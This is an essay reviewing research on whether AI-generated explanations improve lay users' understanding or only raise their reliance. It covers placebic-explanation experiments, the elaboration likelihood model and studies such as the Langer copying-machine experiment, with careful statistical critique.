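# Do AI explanations inform people with limited background, or only persuade them?

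## What it means for an explanation to work as a placebo

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. Someone with no medical training who is worried about a mole can submit a photograph of it and might get back a diagnosis of melanoma, with a few fluent sentences explaining that the border is ragged and the colour is uneven. Designers include these reasons on the assumption that they help people judge whether the diagnosis is right. A dermatologist can use them that way. The person with the mole does not know how ragged the border of a harmless mole can be, so they cannot use the reasons to check the diagnosis, but they may still find it more believable because it came with reasons.

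Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, put lay people in roughly this position. An image classifier produced the verdicts, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, was given each verdict and prompted to explain it to a lay person. When the classifier was wrong, the language model produced reasons for the wrong verdict. For example, one harmless mole was labelled melanoma, with the explanation that "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

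In medicine, a placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that makes patients feel better without any active ingredient. The active ingredient of an explanation is its content. An explanation works as a placebo if adding it makes people follow the AI more, even though its content makes little difference and they understand no more than before.

Testing whether an explanation works as a placebo takes at least three groups of people, who all get the AI's answer. One group gets no explanation, one gets an informative explanation, and one gets a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but tells the reader nothing new ("this is melanoma because it has the features of melanoma"). The presence effect is the change in behaviour from adding an explanation, whatever its content. The content effect is the difference in behaviour between people who get an informative explanation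 and people who get an uninformative or wrong one. If explanations work as placebos, the presence effect should be sizeable and the content effect near zero. A study with only the first two groups cannot separate the two effects.

### Kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers anything an AI system displays as the reason for its answer. The main kinds look quite different on the screen:

- A factor list names the inputs that weighed most and gives each a number. In SHAP, a widely used method, the numbers and a baseline value add up to the system's prediction.
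- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the verdict.
- Similar cases are stored examples that resemble the new one and carry the same label as the verdict.
- Written reasons are ordinary prose, nowadays usually from a language model.
- A reasoning trace is the text that some language models generate before they give an answer. Most companies show users a summary of it.

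These kinds of explanation make different demands on the reader. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality Without Usefulness* that factor lists require statistical literacy, which the intended audience typically lacks, so developers now use language models to turn the lists into prose. Almost anyone can read the prose, but evaluating it is harder, and the ease of reading may hide that difficulty.

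An explanation also does not have to be a true account of how the answer was produced. GPT-4V had no part in reaching the skin verdicts it explained. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) stress in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that even a reasoning trace, which looks like a record of the model's thinking, need not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Reliance, comprehension and trust

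Reliance means following the AI's answer in one's own decision. Whether that is a good thing depends on the answer, which gives four cases.

| | The person follows the AI | The person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

Two rates sum up the table: the share of right answers that people follow, *r*, and the share of wrong answers that they follow, *w*. If a question has only two possible answers and the AI is right with probability *p*, a person's accuracy is

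*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *w*).

If an explanation raises both rates by the same amount *d*, people agree with the AI more often and their accuracy changes by *d* · (2*p* − 1). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a ten-point rise in agreement raises accuracy by six points, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study can therefore report that explanations improved decisions when they only persuaded people to agree more. The gap between *r* and *w* is a better measure, because it widens only if people follow the AI more selectively.

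Palod and colleagues avoided the problem by making the AI right exactly half the time, so that agreeing with it more often would not by itself improve accuracy. They gave high-school graduates problems from India's JEE-Advanced engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, people accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published accuracy). With a written argument for the answer, they accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. With the full reasoning trace, they accepted 76% and about 55%.

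Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", a stronger claim than these figures support. Acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the gap between them widened. But each condition had only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about ten points. The claim of false persuasion depends on the rise in acceptance of wrong answers, which is well within that margin.

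Comprehension is understanding that a person can demonstrate in a test. Some tests measure understanding of the system by asking the person to predict what it will do, say how its output would change if an input changed, or notice a case it is likely to get wrong. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommend prediction tasks of this sort, followed by interviews. Other tests measure understanding of the subject itself. Someone who has learned about moles from an AI's explanations should be better at judging new photographs without the AI's help. A person can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, for example if they learn which photographs the classifier handles badly but nothing about melanoma. Reliance on the AI is not evidence of either kind of understanding, because a person who follows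 a good AI blindly will mostly be right.

Trust ratings are another measure, and they are easy to collect. Researchers ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I can trust AI system". In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often. They also used its explanations somewhat more (a correlation of .26) and looked at the underlying evidence somewhat less (−.29). As one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But stated trust accounts for only 7 or 8% of the differences between people in what they consulted. An explanation that raises trust ratings may therefore lead people to check less, and researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether checking less was wise.

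### Four kinds of limited capacity

A low-capacity user is a person who lacks the knowledge, attention or skill to evaluate the explanation for the task at hand. Whether someone is a low-capacity user depends on the situation, so a cardiologist is one when reading an AI's reasons about a tax return.

Studies that claim to compare people of high and low capacity measure at least four different things:

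- *Subject knowledge* is what the dermatologist has and the person with the mole lacks. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier findings that explanations barely affect performance when users know little about the domain, and that plausible advice leads such people to accept wrong information.
- *Knowledge of AI* means knowing, for instance, that a language model can write good-sounding reasons for any verdict. It does not come with subject knowledge. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) notes that what is obvious to an AI expert may be incomprehensible to a specialist in another field.
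- *Attention and mental ability* include the time a person has, whatever else is competing for their mind, and how much they can hold in it at once.
- *Motivation* is the willingness to make the effort. Researchers often measure it as need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because they fail in different ways and call for different remedies. Money or a quiet room may help a distracted expert, but a lay person would still not know what a melanoma looks like. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment, which addresses motivation but not their lack of physics knowledge. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that, when explanations were on the screen, people with a high need for cognition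 were no more accurate than others and reported no lower mental load. That counts against a simple account based on motivation, but it has no bearing on whether a dermatologist would have done better.

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who knew enough about the subject to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer. They deliberately excluded people with less background, arguing that for them "every explanation is equally opaque". That is reasonable for comparing explanations with one another, but it leaves out the people on whom a placebo should work best, since a reader who finds all explanations equally opaque can react only to the presence of an explanation.

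### Three accounts of what explanations do

The *informing account* holds that explanations change people's behaviour by improving their understanding. Mueller and colleagues accept that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but hold that persuasion "comes only as a consequence of understanding" how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. If this is right, good explanations should make people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, bad reasons should discourage reliance, and placebic explanations should have no effect. Comprehension scores should rise along with the change in behaviour.

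Evidence supports the account. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help, and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. But if the AI was usually right, people could also have become more accurate by agreeing with it more often. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people chose suitable exercises for others. Those who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved their own skill at the task more than those who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. This improvement is harder to attribute to agreement with the AI.

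The *cue account* is the placebo claim in the strict sense. A cue is a surface feature, such as length or a confident tone, that people use to judge an answer without evaluating its content. The mere presence of a reason can be a cue. The word "placebic" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who tested empty excuses on people waiting to use a copying machine. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes their finding as showing that people notice when a reason is missing but may be content with an empty one.

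An AI explanation may work as a placebo by changing the user's impression of the system. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) hypothesizes that users who see a rationale will think the assistant is more intelligent, because it seems able to connect its outputs to reasons. Xu describes a more direct route in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An expert checks the explanation against existing knowledge, but for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. In either case, users should rely more on both right and wrong answers, placebic explanations should work about as well as informative ones, and comprehension should not change. The effect should also be largest in people who cannot evaluate the content.

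The *cost account* holds that people may not check whether an explanation supports the AI's answer if they decide that checking isn't worth the time and effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this idea with mazes of varying difficulty, in which some explanations marked the AI's path in colour and others described it in words. The account predicts that overreliance will fall when an explanation makes errors easy to spot, and that more people will check when a mistake has worse consequences for them. An explanation that is as laborious to check as the problem is to solve should not reduce overreliance at all.

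The cue and cost accounts are easy to confuse because both predict that people will accept a long, plausible text without checking it. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work has found that people given long written explanations do tend to believe what sounds plausible without examining its accuracy or logic. The accounts differ on what would change this behaviour. If people are saving effort, an easier check or a bigger reward should make them more careful. If they lack the knowledge to check, neither will help, because they have only cues to go on. Both accounts could be true of the same person on different tasks, and an explanation could inform one reader while working as a cue for another.

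### Belief in AI as a different placebo

Another line of research uses "placebo" for the effect of merely believing that an AI is helping. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was reading their stress from a webcam and adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. There was no AI. In the second of two experiments, with 75 people in the analysis, participants expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 21 without it. They solved 61% either way, yet afterwards rated their performance with the sham AI higher.

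It is hard to talk people out of believing that an AI will help them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, warned half their participants that the AI would make them worse at recognising letters, but those participants still expected to do better with it. This time performance did change slightly. Responses were 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI switched on, and accuracy was 90.1% against 89.4%. In an online follow-up, people who had to prove they had understood the warning stopped expecting to give more correct answers, but still expected to be faster. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse labelled as AI. The students' expectations rose, but their pointing performance, workload and usability ratings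 did not change.

In these experiments the AI itself is the sham, and the outcome is how well people do, or think they do, at their own task. The AI gives no answer that they could wrongly follow, so overreliance, as defined in the table, cannot arise. When an explanation works as a placebo, the AI and its answer are real but the reason is empty. Experiments on explanations can separate the two effects by giving every group the same AI, described the same way, so that general faith in AI is equal at the start. A reason that makes the system look clever may then raise that faith, and under the cue account this increase is part of the presence effect.

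## Why limited capacity should make reasons work as cues

The cue account predicts that people who cannot evaluate a reason will respond to the mere fact that one was given. Psychologists developed the underlying theory in the 1970s and 1980s, in experiments on favours between strangers and on messages about campus policy. The theory is more detailed than the placebo comparison suggests, but the evidence for it is weaker than readers might expect of such a well-known theory.

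### The copying-machine experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, proposed that people often handle requests by habit. If a request has the familiar form of a favour plus a reason, they comply without attending to what the reason says. To test this, an experimenter sat in a library at the City University of New York and waited for people to use the copying machine. Just before each person put money in, the experimenter said how many pages he or she had (5 or 20) and asked to go first. The 120 people heard one of three wordings:

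- no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- an empty reason: the same question, plus "because I have to make copies"
- a real reason: the same question, plus "because I'm in a rush"

The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
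| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Small favours showed the placebo pattern. The empty reason raised compliance by 33 points, and the real reason did no better. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, while the real reason raised compliance by 18 points. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think about a reason once the favour inconveniences them.

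The 33-point rise comes from only five people, though, since 9 of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 with an empty one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts its standard error at 14 points. He also estimates that the empty reason raised compliance by 33 points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19, so the experiment can't establish that the size of the favour mattered. When small and large favours are pooled, compliance rises from 37.5% with no reason to 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one, which looks as if a reason's content mattered as much as its presence. For small favours, 93% of people agreed when given an empty reason, so a real one had almost no room to do better.

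When the favour was large, three quarters of those who heard the empty reason refused. Retellings usually leave out this result, shown in the bottom row. For example, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Gelman, wrote that people accepted almost anything with the general form of an explanation.

Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also approached people at copying machines. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer complied with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reasons. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original findings. However, her wordings differed from Langer's, and someone might refuse "I don't want to wait" because it sounds selfish but still accept an empty reason like "I have to make copies". Langer and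 her colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular one.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, tested this idea on Finnish students, average age 18, who were supposed to wear an activity monitor for a week. Some of the daily text reminders gave a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", and others did not. According to a summary by the behavioural-science consultancy Irrational Labs, the reasons made no reliable difference, and students wore the monitor for about 75 hours on average whatever they received. We would expect this from the bottom row of Langer's results, since wearing a monitor for a week is a larger favour than waiting for five photocopies.

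A more basic problem with applying the 1978 result to AI explanations is that everyone at the copier knew enough to see that "because I have to make copies" was an empty reason. Anyone who missed this lacked attention or motivation, and people apparently had both when the favour was larger. The person with the mole is motivated but lacks the knowledge, so a theory that covers both cases has to treat ability separately from motivation.

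### Two models of persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built such a theory, the elaboration likelihood model. By elaboration they mean thinking carefully about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. As Petty and Cacioppo set it out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, the model works roughly as follows:

1. People want to hold correct opinions, but the effort they will make varies. Personal relevance and responsibility increase it.
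2. Effort is useless without ability. Distraction, a confusing text or a lack of prior knowledge reduces ability.
3. If people have both motivation and ability, they evaluate the arguments. Their opinion moves towards the message if their thoughts about it are mostly favourable, and away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.
4. If people lack either one, they fall back on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. This is the peripheral route. If there is no cue, they keep their old opinion.

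The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and the model assumes that cues matter more the less people examine the arguments. Opinions formed from cues should also fade sooner and predict behaviour less well. That is limited reassurance about AI advice, because people often act on it at once.

Petty and Cacioppo discuss people who are motivated to evaluate arguments but lack the ability. Such people "may be forced to rely on shortcut inferences". They compare them to a student who sits a multiple-choice exam without knowing the material and reasons that "a" is rarely the right answer. The student may be thinking hard, but about test-taking rather than the subject. Similarly, a patient worried about a mole may think hard about how thorough an AI's explanation seems without getting closer to knowing whether the mole is dangerous.

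The chapter also gives an example of reasons working as cues. An imaginary cigarette advertisement lists twenty reasons to prefer one brand. An older smoker might study the reasons about tar, while a teenager who doesn't smoke might think better of the brand simply because there are twenty reasons.

The heuristic-systematic model is similar but explains more about why cues work. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, argues that people learn simple rules from experience, for instance that statements by experts are usually true. Applying a rule takes little effort but leads to more mistakes than examining the arguments (systematic processing). People therefore examine the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort, and otherwise use a rule. This trade-off makes the model similar to the cost account. The model also implies that a cue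 works only on people who have learned the rule behind it. Under this model, if an AI's written reason persuades people as a cue, it does so because they have learned from experience that those who can give reasons are usually right.

### Quantity and quality of arguments

Both models predict that quality matters most to people who examine a message and superficial features matter most to people who don't. Researchers usually vary motivation by telling some students that a proposal will affect them personally. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students who expected to face a new exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments for it, while students it would not affect responded mainly to the expertise of the source. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a later dissertation,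 found in two experiments that argument strength made more difference to people with more at stake.

For AI explanations, the number of arguments is a more relevant cue than the source, because it is part of the explanation itself. In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, strong or weak. Students with little at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For students with a lot at stake, adding strong arguments increased agreement and adding weak ones reduced it.

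Other experiments do not show this neat reversal. Chaiken gave students two or six arguments from a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the speaker. The other students were more persuaded by the likeable speaker, regardless of the number of arguments, perhaps because likeability was the more conspicuous cue. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* gave some students a real stake in the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Overall, nine arguments of moderate quality persuaded students no more than three did. The number of arguments can evidently work as a cue, but not reliably.

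These experiments vary motivation. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) looked at knowledge, which is closer to the low-capacity user's situation. They asked 120 students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it, then divided them into thirds by the number of items listed. A week or two later, the students read an interview that gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and each ran to about 80 or about 160 words. The longer versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points.

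The least knowledgeable students moved 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale when the arguments were long than when they were short (calculated from the published averages). For the most knowledgeable students, length made a difference of 0.1 points. Strong arguments moved the most knowledgeable students 1.1 points further than weak ones did. The least knowledgeable students moved slightly further in response to weak arguments, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

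As the cue account predicts, padding persuaded the people who knew least. But the statistical evidence that the groups differed is weak, especially for length. Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and students who can list many facts about the environment may simply care more about it.

Afterwards, the students also rated how valid the arguments were. The least knowledgeable gave the strong arguments 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones 6.4, while the most knowledgeable gave them 10.3 and 5.8. So the students who knew least could tell good arguments from bad when asked, but their opinions did not reflect it. They seem to have had an ability they didn't use, whereas a lay person reading about the border of a mole may not have it at all.

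Distraction is a cleaner way to vary ability because researchers can assign it at random. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976), students noted where an X flashed on a screen while they listened to a message that was either easy or hard to argue against. As the Xs came faster, students agreed more with the message that was easy to argue against and less with the other. Distraction had made them worse at noticing both flaws and merits, so the message's content affected their agreement less. The experiment supports only half of the theory, because it shows that people with less spare attention respond less to content, but not that they rely on a cue instead.

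"Strong" and "weak" are also hard to define. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) objects that Petty and Cacioppo's method defines strong arguments by the favourable thoughts they produce in readers. If so, the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them follows largely from the definition. Wood and colleagues' strong arguments also cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while one weak argument cited a friend's father, so part of the difference in quality may have come from the source acting as a cue. Studies of AI can avoid this problem because researchers can check whether an answer is right without asking readers what they think of the reasons.

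### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested explanations rather than arguments for a policy. People read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and rated how satisfying the explanation was. Some explanations were good. The bad ones only restated the finding, so they were placebic in the sense used here. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain areas or brain scans, which added nothing to the logic.

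The researchers compared 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The novices and the students also found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it, and the effect was largest for the bad explanations. The students still showed this effect at the end of their course. The experts did not show it, and they liked the good explanations less with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

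Later work has largely confirmed the effect on people without expertise. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) found it in 385 college students. Pictures of brain scans added nothing beyond the text, and irrelevant facts from other sciences had a smaller effect. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether neuroscience worked only by making explanations longer. People did find longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience had a separate effect. When people chose between a good and a bad explanation, they usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain.

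These experiments are better evidence than the copying machine experiment that a cue can keep people from noticing a missing reason. Novices could recognise a circular explanation when nothing distracted them from it, so the experiments do not show that novices ignore content. But people can spot circularity without knowing anything about the brain, and many faults in an AI's explanation are harder to see. The experiments also measured satisfaction, and a person can find an explanation satisfying without acting on it.

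### Predictions for AI explanations

A simple formula makes the trade-off between content and cues precise. Suppose a person gives weight *e*, between 0 and 1, to the content of an explanation and the remaining weight to the fact that there is one. Let *c* be the pull of having a reason at all. Let *q* be the pull of the content, which is positive if it supports the answer, zero if it is empty and negative if it exposes a mistake. Adding an explanation then changes reliance by

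(1 − *e*) · *c* + *e* · *q*.

An empty explanation raises reliance by (1 − *e*) · *c*, and replacing it with an informative one adds *e* · *q*. If *c* is 10 percentage points and *q* is 20, the empty explanation raises reliance by 8 points for a low-capacity user with *e* = 0.2, and the informative one adds 4 more. For an expert with *e* = 0.8, the empty explanation raises reliance by 2 points and the informative one adds 16 more. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the differences follows from the models.

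| | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence effect** (an empty explanation compared with none) | Positive, for right and wrong answers alike | Near zero, or negative if the emptiness arouses suspicion |
| **Content effect** (an informative explanation compared with an empty or wrong one) | Near zero | Large, with more reliance on right answers and less on wrong ones |

Experiments with placebic AI explanations on lay people can test the left-hand column. To show that limited capacity is the cause, they must also include people with more capacity, because experts might react to an empty reason in the same way. Estimating how much an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many people in total as estimating the effect in a single group with the same precision. Many studies, including the copying-machine experiment, are too small for this.

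The top right-hand cell is the least certain. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff prefers a model in which mental capacity is elastic and expands as a task demands more. People who examine the content may then have enough attention left for the cues as well. His meta-analysis supported two of the hypotheses he drew from the model. If he is right, an expert could show both a content effect and a presence effect, so confident prose could still sway people who know the subject.

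### One process or two

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division between cues and arguments. They argue that people handle both in the same way, by drawing conclusions from whatever evidence they have. "An expert said it, so it's probably true" is an inference, just like "the border is ragged, so it's probably melanoma". In their view, cues only seem special because experimenters tend to describe the source in a line and spread the arguments over a page. When they gave people long, complicated information about the source, it had more influence on those who were motivated to think, as arguments usually do.

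Defenders of the two-route theory can reply that it never equated cues with sources or arguments with text. Petty and Cacioppo count anything that helps a person judge the merits of a proposal as an argument, and say that the same feature can be an argument for one person and a cue for another. Defenders can also cite the 1984 experiment, where adding weak arguments helped persuade people who put in little effort but put off those who put in more. If low effort were only a weaker version of high effort, we would expect a smaller effect in the low-effort group, not the opposite one. But Kruglanski and Thompson can also explain the reversal, since people who count arguments use different evidence from people who read them.

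The dispute affects the remedy more than the table, because both sides expect a person who cannot use the content to rely on something easier. But if there is only one process, making the content easy enough to use should produce a content effect even in lay people. The students who could tell strong arguments from weak ones when asked give some reason to think this is possible.

### When it is reasonable to follow a cue

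Someone who relies on a cue isn't necessarily making a mistake. Whether the mere presence of a reason is good evidence depends on how often wrong answers come with one too, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right before one sees a reason. Let *a* be the share of right answers that come with a good-looking reason, and *b* the share of wrong answers that do. After a person sees a good-looking reason, the probability that the answer is right becomes

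*p* · *a* / (*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*).

Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time.

| Right answers with a good-looking reason | Wrong answers with a good-looking reason | Chance that an answer with such a reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% |

The top row might describe a human adviser who finds it hard to justify a mistaken answer. Ignoring this adviser's reasons would be foolish, because an answer without a good reason is right only 25% of the time. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate an argument's length with its strength in a similar way, because the strong arguments they have met tended to be longer and more detailed.

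In the bottom row, the reason doesn't help a person tell right answers from wrong ones. The language model that Xu and colleagues used may come close to this case, because it justified wrong skin-cancer verdicts as well as right ones. A person who trusts reasons from such a system as much as they would in the top row will be 87.5% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time.

That misplaced confidence can change a decision. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions alone is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI has a 44% chance of being right, so the person should keep their own answer. But if the person wrongly believes the AI is three times as likely to give such a reason when it is right as when it is wrong, they will estimate its chance of being right at 70% and switch.

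The same explanation can belong in different rows for different readers, because readers differ in which reasons look good to them. A dermatologist may recognize most of the reasons given for wrong diagnoses as bad, so *b* is low. Nearly all of those reasons look good to a lay person, so *b* is high and would fall only if the system gave worse-looking reasons, or none, when it was wrong.

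## Experiments with explanations that contain no information

Most experiments on AI explanations have no group that receives an empty, or "placebic", explanation, so they cannot separate the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of what it says. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* raises the question of whether explanations build trust by improving understanding or only by acting as a "blind signal for trust and reliance". Since 2019, a few studies have tried to find out by giving some people empty explanations. In some of these studies, people trusted or followed the AI more as a result. In others, people recognized that the explanations were empty. Where researchers tested what people had learned, they found that people had learned nothing from the empty explanations.

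### What an empty explanation controls for

Adding an explanation changes several things at once. There is more text on the screen, people spend longer on the page, the system seems more forthcoming, and people may learn something. A placebic explanation brings all of these changes except the learning, so it splits the total effect of an explanation into the presence effect and the content effect:

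(informative − none) = (placebic − none) + (informative − placebic)

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that researchers can credit an explanation's content only with the effect it has beyond that of a placebic explanation, which contains no information.

Comparing a real explanation with a placebic one isolates the effect of information only if information is the only difference between them. They should be about equally long, since people find longer explanations more satisfying whatever they contain. They should also sound equally confident, appear in the same place and format, and stay on the screen for the same time. The placebic explanation must not add a new claim, such as a statement of how sure the system is.

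*Beyond Satisfaction* gives examples from an experiment on Social Security, the US state pension. People who claim it later get larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age to claim depends largely on how long they will live. Participants saw the lifespans of imaginary people and chose the age at which each should claim. The texts below are partly abridged.

| Best filing age | Placebic explanation | Informative explanation |
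|---|---|---|
| 70, single person | "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." | "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", which raises the monthly payments. |
| 62, both spouses | The best ages get this couple the most money over their lifetimes. They depend on each spouse's benefit, age and lifespan. | "Both spouses have short lifespans, so they should file earlier", which gives them more years of payments. |
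| 67 and 70, married couple | The best ages depend on benefits, ages, lifespans and marital status. Filing at 67 and 70 gives this couple the best payout. | Both will live long, so they should file late. The spouse with the lower benefit also gets spousal benefits, which stop growing at 67, so that spouse should file then. |

The placebic texts repeat what participants could already see, while the informative ones give a rule that participants can apply to the next case. Both have the same tone, but their lengths sometimes differ. For the couple who should file at 62, the full placebic text is nearly twice as long as the informative one, which gives it an advantage if participants find longer explanations more convincing.

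### A nutrition app and an unwanted salad

Eiband and colleagues believed theirs was the first experiment of this kind. They asked 30 people to plan meals on a phone for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got placebic ones and ten got real ones. When the app asked for personal data, for example, the placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real one was that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs. At lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

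Afterwards participants rated statements on a five-point scale. For "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. On three of the other four trust statements, the median was 3 without explanations and 4 with either kind. People who had read the placebic explanations also felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data (a median of 4, against 3 without explanations), although they had learned nothing about it.

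Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in the placebic group and four in the group with real explanations. Taken at face value, the presence effect on reliance is 40 percentage points and the content effect is zero. But even if the placebic text made no difference, the four salad choosers in the no-explanation and placebic groups would all fall in the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

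The placebic text also contained some information. It stated that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but people without explanations apparently did not get the promise of the best result. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise and not to the mere presence of a reason.

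All 30 participants had a background in IT, so the experiment cannot show an effect specific to novices. People who know about computers should be especially likely to notice that "necessary for the algorithm" explains nothing. If the effect is real, knowledge of computing did not protect them from it, at least when only a fictional lunch was at stake. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-stakes task to match the small favour in the 1978 copying-machine experiment, and suggested a test with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

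### What people learn from empty reasons

The Social Security experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* had about six times as many participants and also tested comprehension. The researchers divided 189 Americans into three groups of 63. Everyone did ten practice cases, and after each answer the screen showed the best filing ages. One group also got a placebic message from an AI agent, and another got an informative one. Ten test cases followed without messages, and accurate answers earned a bonus. Participants never had an AI recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment measured learning, not reliance.

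| Average error in years | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice** | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| **Test** | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had read placebic messages were 0.18 years further off than people who had read none, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had read informative messages were 0.53 years closer than the placebic group (p = .0025). So there was a content effect on comprehension and no sign of a useful presence effect. Informative messages improved accuracy by only 0.35 years over no messages, and the evidence for this benefit is weaker (p = .07), although the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The benefit was also modest, since the informative group was still two and a half years off on average, when the largest possible error was eight.

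The placebic and informative groups' average satisfaction with the agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the paper's main argument against judging explanations by satisfaction surveys, and it is fair. But two of the three statements in the satisfaction measure were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it.

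Equal satisfaction also does not show that empty reasons please people. The researchers had expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none. They could ask all three groups only about the practice section, because people without messages had no agent to rate, and satisfaction with the practice did not differ reliably among the groups. People with smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice (the correlation between error and satisfaction was −.39).

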